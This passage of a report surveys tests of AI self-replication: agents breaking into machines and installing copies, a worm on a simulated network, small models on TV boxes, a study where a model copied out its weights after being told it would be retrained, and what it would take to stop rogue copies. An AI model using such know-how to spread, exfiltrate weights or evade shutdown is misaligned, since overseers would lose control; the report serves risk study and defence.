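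*Beyond the Binary* found large differences in developers' safety practices between companies and between countries, with no commonly adopted standards. An August 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *Open Questions On Open Weights*, says the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. It calls Anthropic's position ambiguous, because the company supports open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". OpenAI also expects many other models, including open-source ones, to soon match the abilities its own models showed in July.

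If an open-weight model had carried out the attack on Hugging Face, the company could have cleaned its servers in the same way. But the model's developer could not have stopped the runs or restricted access to the weights. Only the person running the agents or whoever supplied the hardware could have stopped the runs.

Governments would still have some influence after the weights are published. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the US could ban open-weight models that fail a safety assessment, because companies get them from sites like Hugging Face or run them on Amazon, Google or Microsoft servers, which a US ban can reach. A banned model would go underground and become unattractive to ordinary businesses. The article acknowledges that US law can't easily reach facilities and customers abroad, and recommends international cooperation, particularly with China. A ban would probably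 reduce the number of copies substantially. It would have the least effect on people who already have the weights and their own hardware, and the remaining users would tend to be those least worried about the law.

Publishing the weights also has benefits. *Beyond the Binary* mentions research and wider access to powerful tools, and Hugging Face found another during the attack. Its staff first tried to analyse the intruder's commands with leading hosted models, but the models' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. The lack of developer control that helped them would also help a criminal. Hugging Face isn't neutral, since its business depends on open models, but it added that this was not an argument against safeguards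 on hosted models.

An agent built on open weights can copy itself without stealing anything, and experimenters have already had models copy open weights to new machines.

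## Testing whether a system can copy and sustain itself

The most convincing test of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) would be to start one copy of a system on a server, leave it alone for a year, and count how many copies were running on hardware the system had paid for or stolen. Nobody could responsibly run this test, because the system would have to take money from real customers or victims, and some of the most likely ways to make money are crimes. If the system succeeded, the experimenters might also be unable to end the test.

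Evaluators therefore test the parts of this process separately. The system has to copy its weights and scaffold to another machine and get inference working there. It has to obtain the machine, by paying for it or by breaking in. Then the copies have to keep running for months while providers close accounts and administrators clean their servers. Copying and inference are easy to test in a laboratory, because the new copy either answers a query or doesn't. A break-in test is also fairly easy to set up, but the experimenters decide how well to defend the target, which largely determines how hard the test is. Earning money and surviving opposition depend on customers, banks, cloud companies and the police, which a laboratory can only imitate.

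Even tests in simulated environments need careful containment. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released an AI-driven worm on an isolated network where a store of saved software packages stood in for the internet. The agent sometimes rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, so the researchers put every barrier outside the machines it could control.

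### Wijk's threshold

Wijk's 2023 proposal, in which a system in an unmonitored data centre has to fund its own replicas and become plausibly resilient to shutdown, was an attempt to make ARA testable. Wijk didn't think a laboratory could check directly whether a system would escape shutdown or build up billions of dollars, so he made four simplifying assumptions:

- The system only has to go from one copy to a few. The evaluator assumes that it could then go from a few to many.
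- Its resilience only has to be plausible. Wijk suggested that it should either be hard to detect or be able to get computing power from several different kinds of source.
- It only has to cope with the ordinary changes of a year or so.
- Where a realistic test would be unsafe or impractical, the evaluator assumes that circumstances favour the system.

All four assumptions make the threshold easier to reach than survival in the real world. Wijk called them conservative because they make an evaluator more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a real danger. A system could meet the threshold in a laboratory and still die out within a month of release. If a system fails even under these assumptions, that should be reassuring, as long as the evaluators gave it a good scaffold and enough attempts. Wijk was least sure of the assumption about resilience, and admitted that he knew little about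 what it would take to evade a serious shutdown attempt.

Applying the threshold would be expensive and require a lot of judgment, so Wijk also sketched some shorter tasks. One set contained tasks that almost any system capable of ARA should manage, such as opening an email account and a cloud account, installing a small open-weight model on a rented server, and repairing a broken software installation. Passing all of these would not demonstrate ARA, because none involved making money or overcoming a serious obstacle.

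The other set was harder. One task was to complete a freelance web design job that paid about $2,000. Another was to run a model with 30 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) across eight chips, none of which could hold it alone. Wijk thought a system might be capable of ARA and still fail some of these tasks. He proposed that a developer could commit to not training any model that could pass a fixed share of tasks at this level, such as half.

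### The tests of 2023 to 2025

Kinniment and colleagues built four simple agents from 2023 models and gave them 12 tasks related to autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), including a phishing exercise against a particular target. The agents finished only the easiest tasks and made some progress on the others. The results for those agents are now mainly useful as a baseline, because models and scaffolds have improved a great deal.

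In 2025 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai gave 32 AI systems the access they needed to copy themselves, and 11 succeeded. One open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded in 70% of its attempts, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. The Fudan study is good evidence that a model of moderate size can install and run a copy of itself. But the researchers supplied the machine, so the systems did not have to rent or break into one.

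UK AISI took a broader approach in the same year with RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover four areas: obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, installing a replica on new hardware, and staying there for a long time. The institute tested five leading models and concluded that they posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time, although they succeeded at many component tasks and were improving quickly.

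The best-known RepliBench result is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. The score is easy to misread. It is a measure called pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts at a task succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)^10,

which exceeds 50% once *p* is above about 6.7%. A model could therefore reach the mark while failing 13 attempts out of every 14.

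Whether ten attempts is too generous depends on whether the system could try again after a failure. A criminal running a stolen model can restart it as often as he likes, but a system on its own may not be able to try again. A botched attempt to open an account could lead the provider to block it, and a botched installation could crash its only server.

RepliBench also tested each skill separately, but a system would need to use them in sequence to replicate. If it had a 50% chance of success at each of four steps, it would complete all four about 6% of the time. Still, scores on UK AISI's measure of replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, and by the end of that period the obvious next test was to have a system attempt the steps one after another.

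### Breaking in and copying in a single run

Palisade Research tested AI self-replication in May 2026. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes experiments in which an agent on one machine received a single prompt telling it to break into a second machine and install a complete AI system there, including the weights, scaffold and inference software. The targets were websites the researchers had built, each with one simple flaw and no further defences. A run succeeded if the new copy answered a query.

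The main results, all against the same target, were as follows.

| Model | Released | All runs | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 36 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 43 | 37 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 40 | 36 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
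| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50 | 47 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 127 | 85 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 82 | 36 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | – | 124 | 47 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | – | 59 | 48 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Palisade's headline figures leave out the runs in which the model refused. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring ability, and it gives the right number for anyone worried about theft, since a thief can retrain a model until it stops refusing. It makes a big difference for some models. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B both score 33% when refusals are excluded, but GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so the Qwen model produced a working copy almost twice as often across all runs.

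The rate of successful replication rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, mostly because Opus 4.6 was better than the older models at moving about 119 gigabytes of weights to an unfamiliar machine and getting a model running there. The older models could already break in. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced only two working copies. Opus 4.5 also took control every time it didn't refuse. It started the inference software in 26 runs, but the new copy answered in only six. The targets were too easy to show whether the models had also become better at hacking.

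The hosted models had no access to their own weights, so instead of copying themselves, they installed the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, as the researchers had arranged. Opus 4.6 ran on Anthropic's servers while it worked, and Anthropic could have stopped it by closing the account. The copy it installed was a Qwen agent, whose own attempts to replicate would have succeeded at a rate closer to Qwen's 19% than to Opus 4.6's 81%. Palisade included the hosted models to estimate how well open-weight models might do once they catch up, and the 81% is useful for that. It also gives some indication of what Opus 4.6 might do with its own weights if someone leaked them, though a larger model would need more hardware than the test provided.

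The runs with open-weight models are the real cases of replication because those models copied their own weights. The researchers then tested whether the copies could make further copies. In most of these trials, they saved a successful copy of Qwen3.5-122B, restarted it themselves and gave it a new target. The model succeeded in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals. In a stricter version, where the agent had to launch its own successor, the same model produced a working copy in 2 of 32 runs.

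One trial used four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the Canadian machine and did not intervene again. The agent broke into the American machine, installed a copy of itself and started it. That copy did the same on the Finnish machine, and the Finnish copy did the same on the Indian one. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

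A single chain shows that this kind of replication is possible but gives little evidence of how often it would happen. If each copy made only one attempt, with the 33% chance of success that this model showed in the main test, and the attempts were independent, a chain of three successes would occur about 4% of the time and the population would soon die out. But each copy of a worm can attack many machines. A copy that makes four attempts at 33% produces 1.3 new copies on average, so the population would grow.

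The supply of suitable targets matters as much as the success rate, but Palisade didn't test this because the prompt named the target. A suitable machine has to be vulnerable, reachable over the internet and equipped with a powerful graphics chip (GPU), which most servers lack. If one machine in a hundred qualified, a copy with a 33% success rate would have to work through about 300 machines to produce one successor. The true share is unknown. Palisade thinks finding such servers is probably the main bottleneck for replication in the wild, and expects it to ease as capable models shrink and GPUs become more common.

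### A worm on a simulated company network

Guan and colleagues, a team led from the University of Toronto, tested some of what Palisade had left out. They built a network of 33 virtual machines resembling a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices, and released a worm driven by an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one GPU. The worm started on a single machine with no information about the network's layout or weaknesses, then ran for seven days without human help. The researchers repeated this 15 times.

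On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, took administrator control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 61.8% of the network. In a few runs it reached a seventh generation of copies. Only 44% of individual attempts to take over a machine succeeded, but different copies attacked the same difficult machine until one of them got in. This worked because nobody was monitoring the network. Otherwise, dozens of failed attempts on one machine might have revealed the worm.

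The 61.8% needs a further qualification because only five of the 33 machines counted as having a GPU. On the other 28, the worm installed its scaffold and sent its inference requests elsewhere, so these copies, like the bakery assistant's second laptop, weren't replicas in the full sense. In the main runs, the five GPU machines didn't run the model either. The researchers had only 30 GPUs and wanted to test several networks at once, so they served all the inference from a shared pool that they operated.

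In a separate test, Guan and colleagues attached real GPUs, and the worm set up a complete replica with its own inference in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). Together, the two results make it plausible that the worm could have spread without the researchers' pool, but nobody tested this in a week-long run. The researchers acknowledge that their worm may have spread faster than one that started with a single GPU, which would have had to wait its turn to run the model.

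The study's best evidence of adaptation comes from three more machines, whose flaws became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm could read the published descriptions of these flaws while it worked, and it took full control of the machines in 41 of 67 attempts. Defenders can stop a conventional worm by repairing the fixed set of flaws it attacks, but this one could use flaws published after its model was trained. This adaptation is real but narrow, and it doesn't show that the system could cope with a frozen bank account or a cloud company that had learned to recognise it.

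The model relied on an elaborate scaffold that the researchers had written. The scaffold split the work into phases, kept a record of what had failed, and supplied ready-made tools for packaging and launching a new copy. With these tools, the worm copied itself to 88% of the machines it had taken over. Without them, the model kept making errors in the installation. A criminal could build a similar scaffold, so the result is still relevant to the risk of deliberate release, but a model acting on its own would have to write the scaffold first.

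The same finding makes a failed test less reassuring. Earlier evaluators had concluded that small open-weight models were too weak to pose much threat of this kind. Guan and colleagues argue that those models reasoned well enough but lacked information that a better scaffold could supply. If they are right, a developer who sees a model fail with a plain scaffold has learned that this combination fails, but much less about whether the same weights would fail with a better scaffold. Palisade used general-purpose scaffolds and did not try to optimise them for the open-weight models, so its figures for those models may also be too low.

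### Small models on cheap devices

Both of these studies needed data-centre-grade GPUs. Zhou and Freeman (2026), researchers at Anthropic, asked whether a system could do without them. On 12 October they reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from being able to spread across household devices such as smart ovens and unbranded Android TV boxes. They drew on several experiments, which people have sometimes treated as one.

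华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes one test in which Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, tried to install a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, and get inference running on nine types of hardware. It succeeded on eight. The machines ranged from a small developer board to a computer with a high-end gaming card. Drivers and software versions conflict in different ways on each machine, so a worm with a fixed installation script would fail on most of them.

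The researchers also let each copy leave notes for later ones. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that success at the installation task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. So a line of copies could get better at spreading without any change to its weights.

In the experiment that drew the most attention, Zhou and Freeman bought 15 Android TV boxes at about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model with 26 billion parameters, so they split the model across all 15. It ran at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, or about 43 minutes per thousand tokens. They showed that such hardware can run a fairly capable model very slowly, but because they split and installed the model themselves, they left open whether a model could put the cluster together.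 Wijk's harder set of tasks included a similar job, spreading a model over several chips, which the system had to do without help.

*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes a blogger's informal test of a model with 1 billion parameters on a small, cheap home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, about the same as a TV box. The model wrote 13 tokens per second and followed most of its instructions, but it also issued a command for a garage light that wasn't on the list of devices it could control. A version four times the size would not fit alongside the computer's normal work. The test used only six prompts on one evening, but it illustrates a difficulty for any system trying to run on such devices. The models that fit on one device are unreliable, and better models need a group of devices that stay connected to each other.

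Zhou and Freeman tested spreading separately. They set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, behind a firewall, and planted a worm on one. Of the open-weight models they tried, only GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face had used to analyse the July attack, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

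The devices in this experiment had an open port with no login, so the worm didn't have to break in. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) adds that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the imitated devices were too small for it. The worm copied a model with 8 billion parameters from device to device. The more capable GLM-5.2 never moved, as Opus 4.6 never moved in Palisade's test, and switching off GLM-5.2's server would probably have stopped the spread. Zhou and Freeman disclosed both limits and described the result as an upper bound, so a real attempt would succeed less often.

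Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, thought the disclosures invalidated the claim. He pointed out that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs, that the programs had been instructed to spread, and that the targets had been left open. The experiment, he wrote, "was engineered to succeed". He is right about the trial with the eight devices, which doesn't demonstrate hacking or a capable system copying itself. But Zhou and Freeman had already conceded this, and Saxton quotes them as writing "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The objection also doesn't apply to the installation results, which are new and don't depend on an open port.

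The results of one study don't reliably fill the gaps in another. Palisade's agents broke into machines, the Toronto worm found its own targets, and Anthropic's small model could get itself running on unfamiliar hardware, but these were different models with different scaffolds, on networks that suited them. A small model that can do each step in a laboratory may still fail to complete them all, as the smaller models did in Anthropic's trial.

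Zhou and Freeman expect that to change soon. If models of up to 30 billion parameters keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2 in these simplified tests by the end of 2026, and small replicators that carry their own weights may be possible soon after. They call the date a rough estimate, and it applies to a test with open ports and no defenders. A worm that survives on real devices could come much later. Progress has also been uneven. In Palisade's results, two versions of GPT-5 produced no copies in 132 runs without a refusal, and then GPT-5.4 had a 33% success rate. Extrapolating from the first two would have predicted no copies from GPT-5.4, so the estimate could as easily be too late as too early.

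Zhou and Freeman also estimate that a population of such copies might double in days. The trial couldn't measure sustained growth because its eight devices allowed only three doublings from a single copy. Palisade's copies took 30 to 60 minutes each, but on far better hardware and with the next target already chosen.

### What separates these tests from survival in the wild

None of the 2026 studies included anyone trying to stop the system. Palisade's targets had no intrusion detection. Guan and colleagues' network had no antivirus software or active firewall, so their result could overstate how well the worm would do against a competent security team. But they also deliberately left out features that would have helped the worm hide, so a determined criminal could build a more capable one. None of these worms had to last longer than seven days, and that was on an unguarded network. Even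 plausible resilience, which is all that Wijk's second assumption requires, remains almost untested.

In all three studies, the system also had instructions to spread. In this respect the tests are realistic for deliberate release, because a criminal would give the same instructions. A system that escapes against its developer's wishes would have to be inclined to copy itself without such instructions, and these studies measured only ability.

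*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* summarises some separate evidence on whether models are inclined to replicate. Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that over half of the models they tested tried to replicate when put under operational pressure and given access to a computer cluster. After Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, it copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials of a controlled test, compared with 0.5% without that training. UK AISI, however, has reported no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations. Models can evidently acquire the inclination in situations that researchers construct for the purpose, but it is much less clear how often ordinary use would produce it.

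The largest gap in the testing is that no study had a system earn its own upkeep, which may cost less than people imagine. Palisade puts the rent of a single GPU able to run Qwen3.6-27B at $1–2 an hour, or $720–1,440 for 30 days. One freelance job of about $2,000, like those in Wijk's harder set, would cover that. The system would still have to find a client, pass the payment company's identity checks and deliver work the client accepted, then do it all again the next month.

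A system that could reliably steal hardware, as the Toronto worm was designed to do, would not need to earn money to pay for it. But owners can take their machines back, so the system would have to keep finding new ones, whereas a system that rents hardware can stay as long as the provider tolerates it. Either way, the system has to contend with the people who control the hardware, and no test has yet included them.

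The table below shows which parts of ARA each study tested.

| Study | Copying and starting inference | Getting the hardware | Earning money | Adapting | Lasting under opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues (2023) | Some steps, as separate tasks | Some steps, as separate tasks | No complete attempt | Only within short tasks | No |
| Fudan University (2025) | Yes | No, researchers gave access | No | Limited | No active defenders |
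| UK AISI (RepliBench, 2025) | Yes, as separate tasks | Yes, as separate tasks | Only as part of obtaining resources | Only within tasks | Tasks on persistence, in prepared settings |
| *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) | Yes; hosted models copied an open-weight model | Broke into weak targets named in the prompt | No | Chose its own attack and installation method | No defenders |
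| Guan and colleagues (2026) | Mostly scaffolds; full replicas in a separate test | Found and broke into machines with planted flaws | No, used stolen hardware | Used newly published flaws | Seven days, no defenders |
| Zhou and Freeman (2026) | Yes, but the directing model stayed on its own server | Spread through ports that needed no login | No | Set up unfamiliar hardware; learned from notes | No defenders |

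## Judging whether the copies could still be stopped

No test so far has included anyone trying to remove the copies, so the claim that nobody could stop them rests on argument rather than test results. Stopping them could mean suppression, which keeps the number of copies low, or eradication, which removes all of them. The arguments for irreversibility are mostly about eradication.

### The case for irreversibility

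In 2024, supporters of the claim argued roughly as follows. Suppose a system can earn enough to pay for its own upkeep, and its weights leak or its developer publishes them. The weights soon circulate on peer-to-peer networks, where users fetch files from one another, so there is no central site to delete them from. Anyone with the weights can start the system again. Cloud companies could reboot every machine they own and still miss copies lying idle on private computers, and one of those would be enough to restart the spread. Governments could cut off the internet, but the deliveries that feed cities depend on it too, so complete eradication would do more damage than anyone would accept.

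The argument was about systems that adapt fully, meaning they can hide and resist shutdown. Even with those systems, its supporters thought an irreversible loss of control was likely, not certain. They expected that people could stop the early, clumsier systems if those caused enough disruption, and that the number of copies would probably level off.

A model file on a disk does nothing until a person or a program runs it. Every popular open-weight model is already impossible to delete, but the survival of its files doesn't mean that copies are running and spreading.

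A single surviving copy can't always restart the spread either. It has to produce at least one successor, on average, before somebody removes it. By then defenders know what the system looks like, and device makers may have fixed the vulnerabilities it first used. Critics of the irreversibility claim add that a population large enough to spend large sums of money would attract police attention. The strength of this reply depends on what the police and others can reach, and how fast.

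### Who can act once the developer cannot

The times in this table are rough, and they start when somebody has identified the copy, account or flaw in question.

| Who | What they can reach | How fast | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies | Any machine they rent out | Minutes to hours | Home computers, private server rooms, hosting firms that ignore complaints |
| Network operators | Internet connections, addresses and domain names | Hours to days | Copies that change address; a disconnected copy can still run |
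| Payment firms | Bank accounts, cards, accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges | Hours to days | Cryptocurrency in a private wallet; copies on stolen hardware |
| Device makers | The security hole that lets copies in | Days to months | Devices that get no updates; copies already installed |
| Police and courts | Servers, companies and people within their jurisdiction | Days for an urgent order, months or years for an international operation | Countries that don't cooperate; systems with no operator |

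A cloud company can switch off a machine almost at once, but finding the right machine often takes longer, because a replica built on an open-weight model looks much like a customer running the same model for ordinary business. A replica on a hijacked account is easier to spot because the account's owner gets the bill.

Freezing a bank account also takes time to stop the copies. Those that depend on the account run until their prepaid credit is gone, and a system with several accounts can move its money. But a payment firm can freeze an account once it notices that the identity papers are false, even if it doesn't know that the customer is an AI.

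Companies that host models and model files also have some power to stop the copies. Zhou and Freeman point out that a worm could carry its weights along or download them again from a public hub at each new machine. If it relied on the hub, the hub could block the file, and the copies would then have to pass many gigabytes directly to one another. *personality self replicators* describes agents that are even more dependent on hosts, because they consist of a few text files and call a language model running elsewhere. Such an agent can copy itself far more easily than one that has to move its weights, and could be about as hard to shut down as a computer virus. But the company hosting the model it calls can cut it off, at least until it finds another model.

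Device makers, unlike everyone else in the table, usually slow the spread without removing existing copies, because repairing a flaw only keeps new copies out. Repairs work well on phones and computers that update themselves, but unbranded TV boxes, like those Anthropic bought for its experiment, may never receive one.

Police and courts are usually slow, but they can compel others to act. A court can also authorise officers to delete software from private machines whose owners don't know it is there.

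### Four earlier outbreaks

People have been fighting self-spreading software and botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines, since the 1980s.

| Outbreak | Machines infected | Time to suppression | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm (1988) | About 6,000, by a rough guess | A few days | Nothing active |
| Conficker (from 2008) | Several million to 15 million, depending on the estimate | About three months until defenders began blocking its operators | Nearly a million infected machines six years later |
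| Emotet (from 2014) | 1.6 million between April 2020 and January 2021 | Almost seven years, then one coordinated operation | Some of its operators, who had it running again within ten months |
| Qakbot (from 2008) | More than 700,000 | About 15 years, then one operation | Its operators, who were sending new infected emails by December 2023 |

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released his worm on 2 November 1988, and it reached perhaps a tenth of the internet. Programmers at several universities analyzed it and sent out fixes within about a day. Some sites had disconnected for safety and so missed the emailed instructions. The worm had a small, fixed set of methods of attack, and the people who ran the machines largely knew one another, so this is the easiest case and the least like anything that could happen now.

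Conficker spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had repaired the month before, on computers whose owners hadn't installed the repair. Each day, every infected machine generated a list of 250 domain names and checked them for instructions. In February 2009 a coalition of companies and researchers began registering or blocking those names in advance. The operators answered with a version that generated 50,000 names a day, and the coalition persuaded domain registries around the world to block those as well. The blocking largely worked, and the operators never made much use of their enormous network. But it didn't remove the worm from any computer. Machines stayed infected for years after the attackers had abandoned them, and national clean-up campaigns had no visible effect. Few owners had a reason to hurry, because Conficker was doing little by then.

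The Emotet and Qakbot operations went further by removing the malware from infected machines. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over Emotet's servers and used them to send infected machines a program that would delete the malware in April. Emotet returned that November on machines that another criminal network, TrickBot, already controlled. By early 2022 it had infected about 130,000 machines. In August 2023, the FBI redirected Qakbot's traffic to its own servers, sent infected machines a command to uninstall the malware, and seized $8.6 million in cryptocurrency, but announced no arrests.

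In both operations, the police could clean hundreds of thousands of machines quickly because the machines were built to take commands from a central server, which the police now controlled. But they failed to remove the group of people who knew how to build another botnet.

### Where an adaptive system would differ

Replicas that carry their own weights wouldn't need orders from anywhere. Zhou and Freeman think such a system would be hard to shut down because "there's no centralized point to shut off". Defenders would lose the method that worked against Emotet and Qakbot and would have to find infected machines one at a time, which worked so slowly against Conficker. Euronews (2026) reported a similar worry about Palisade's experiments, that shutting down one infected computer wouldn't be enough once others held working copies. This has been true of every worm since 1988, but unlike those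 worms, each copy could work out its own next move.

Earlier malware also adapted, but people had to make the changes. Conficker's operators needed weeks to respond to the coalition's first move, and Emotet's needed months to rebuild. A system that could read about a repair and look for another way in would shorten those delays. The Toronto worm used flaws published after its model was trained, though nobody was defending the machines. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, called that worm self-sustaining because it was designed to run its model on the machines it infects. Emotet was only a collection of compromised computers without its operators, but a worm like this would keep running after the people who released it were arrested.

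An AI system would also have handicaps that Conficker didn't. Conficker took up well under a megabyte and used few of its host's resources. The model that Palisade's agents installed took up about 119 gigabytes and needed powerful chips, whose owners tend to notice when someone else is using them. Sceptics quoted in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) argue that models are too large to move efficiently and that enough computing power would be hard to find. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the Anthropic post. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried and thought a system spreading over many devices without a central service might be hard to contain.

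Smaller models reduce the problem of size, but they are less capable, and household devices run them slowly. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that AI could take over the internet with a persistent botnet within six to 12 months. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Reuters that the likelihood of AI models spreading on their own is unknown: "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

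### How fast defenders would have to work

A simple calculation shows what "fast enough" would mean. Suppose the copies double every 3 days when nobody opposes them, which is in line with Zhou and Freeman's rough estimate of days. The population then grows at a rate of ln 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.23 a day. If defenders remove copies after an average life of *L* days, they remove a share 1/*L* of the population each day. Starting from *N*₀ copies, the number after *t* days is

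*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × e^((0.23 − 1/*L*)*t*).

Each copy produces an average of 0.23 × *L* successors before somebody removes it. The population shrinks only if that figure is below one, which means an average life, *L*, below about 4.3 days.

| Average life of a copy | Successors per copy | What happens to 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.23 | They fall to one in about 15 days |
| 2 days | 0.46 | They fall to one in about 43 days |
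| 4 days | 0.92 | They fall to one in about 20 months |
| 4.3 days | 1.0 | The number stays level |
| 10 days | 2.3 | They double about every 5 days |
| 30 days | 6.9 | They double about every 3.5 days |

Halving the copies' average life from 4 days to 2 cuts the clean-up from 20 months to six weeks. The number of copies shrinks only if their average life stays below 1.44 times the doubling time. If copies on slow household devices doubled once a month, defenders would have about 43 days on average to find each one.

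The fall to one copy is an average. If removals happen at random, there is about a 58% chance that no copies are left on day 43, and defenders would have to keep removing copies until about day 58 to be 99% sure that none are left.

These figures assume that both rates stay constant, that the copies never run out of new machines or learn to hide, and that defenders can find every copy equally easily. None of these assumptions would hold exactly. Growth would slow as the copies ran out of easy targets, which would help the defenders, but most of the other ways the assumptions fail would help the copies.

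Some copies may be harder to find than others. Suppose 99,000 of the 100,000 copies last 2 days on average, while the other 1,000 sit on neglected machines, last 10 days on average, and spread to similar machines. After 43 days, the larger group has almost gone but the smaller one has grown to roughly 280,000, even though the average life across the starting population was only about 2.1 days, which looks reassuringly short.

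Treating the rates as constant also assumes that defenders can remove more copies per day as the population grows. To give 100,000 copies an average life of 2 days, defenders have to remove about 50,000 of them on the first day. If they could remove only 20,000 a day, the population would keep growing, because 100,000 copies produce about 23,000 new ones a day. The same effort would shrink a population of 80,000, which produces about 18,500 a day. Unopposed, the population would grow from 80,000 to 100,000 in a day.

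The average Conficker infection lasted for years, so owners cleaning up their machines in their own time would be far too slow to stop copies that doubled in number every few days. A cloud company that found a copy on its own machines could easily remove it fast enough. Whether the copies could be stopped therefore depends a good deal on where they run.

### Global measures against a rogue AI

If ordinary removal failed, a government might consider more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, examines three. Vermeer assumes an extreme case in which an AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. He considers only measures with global reach that the United States might take alone and at short notice.

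One way to try to stop the copies is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. A single detonation would produce a strong pulse (more than three-quarters of the peak) over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, the damage is uncertain, because a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold and large computing centres may be among the better-shielded targets. The pulse could also wreck electricity grids that people need to survive and to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers would probably take the detonations for a first strike. Vermeer doubts that all the conditions for using this option could ever be met.

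Shutting down the internet is less destructive, though still very costly, because banks, emergency services and industrial control systems all use it. Vermeer considered three ways to do it:

- **Routing.** The largest network companies tell the rest of the internet how to reach them. If they all withdrew these routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. Most of the companies are probably outside the United States, which would somehow have to control nearly all of them at the same moment.
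- **Domain names.** Twelve organisations run the root servers at the top of the system that turns names into numerical addresses. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Stored copies of the records would keep names working at first, but most lookups would probably fail after a day. An AI could bypass the whole system by using numerical addresses.
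- **Physical connections.** The world has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Private links and satellites would carry some of the rest.

Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from each machine and organise that work without the internet.

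The third measure is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the same machines and use up the computing power. A "hunter/killer" AI would track down the rogue system and delete it. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two measures, but they don't exist yet. Tight restrictions might cause a hunter to lose to an unrestricted opponent, but without them it could become a second rogue AI. The hunter's owners could give it whole data centres, which would be a large advantage over a rogue system that had to scavenge for hardware.

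Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, so prevention matters most. This conclusion fits the extreme case better than it fits a few thousand clumsy copies. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and says they would probably be better wherever authorities could identify specific targets.

### Emergency planning

Local measures need someone with the authority to order them and agreement on when to do so. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, also for RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They warned that containment may fail if a system gains a lot of resources before anyone notices, and recommended that developers rehearse their plans and that governments consider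 requiring incident reports. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish degrees of loss of control so that policymakers can prepare for less severe cases as well as the worst.

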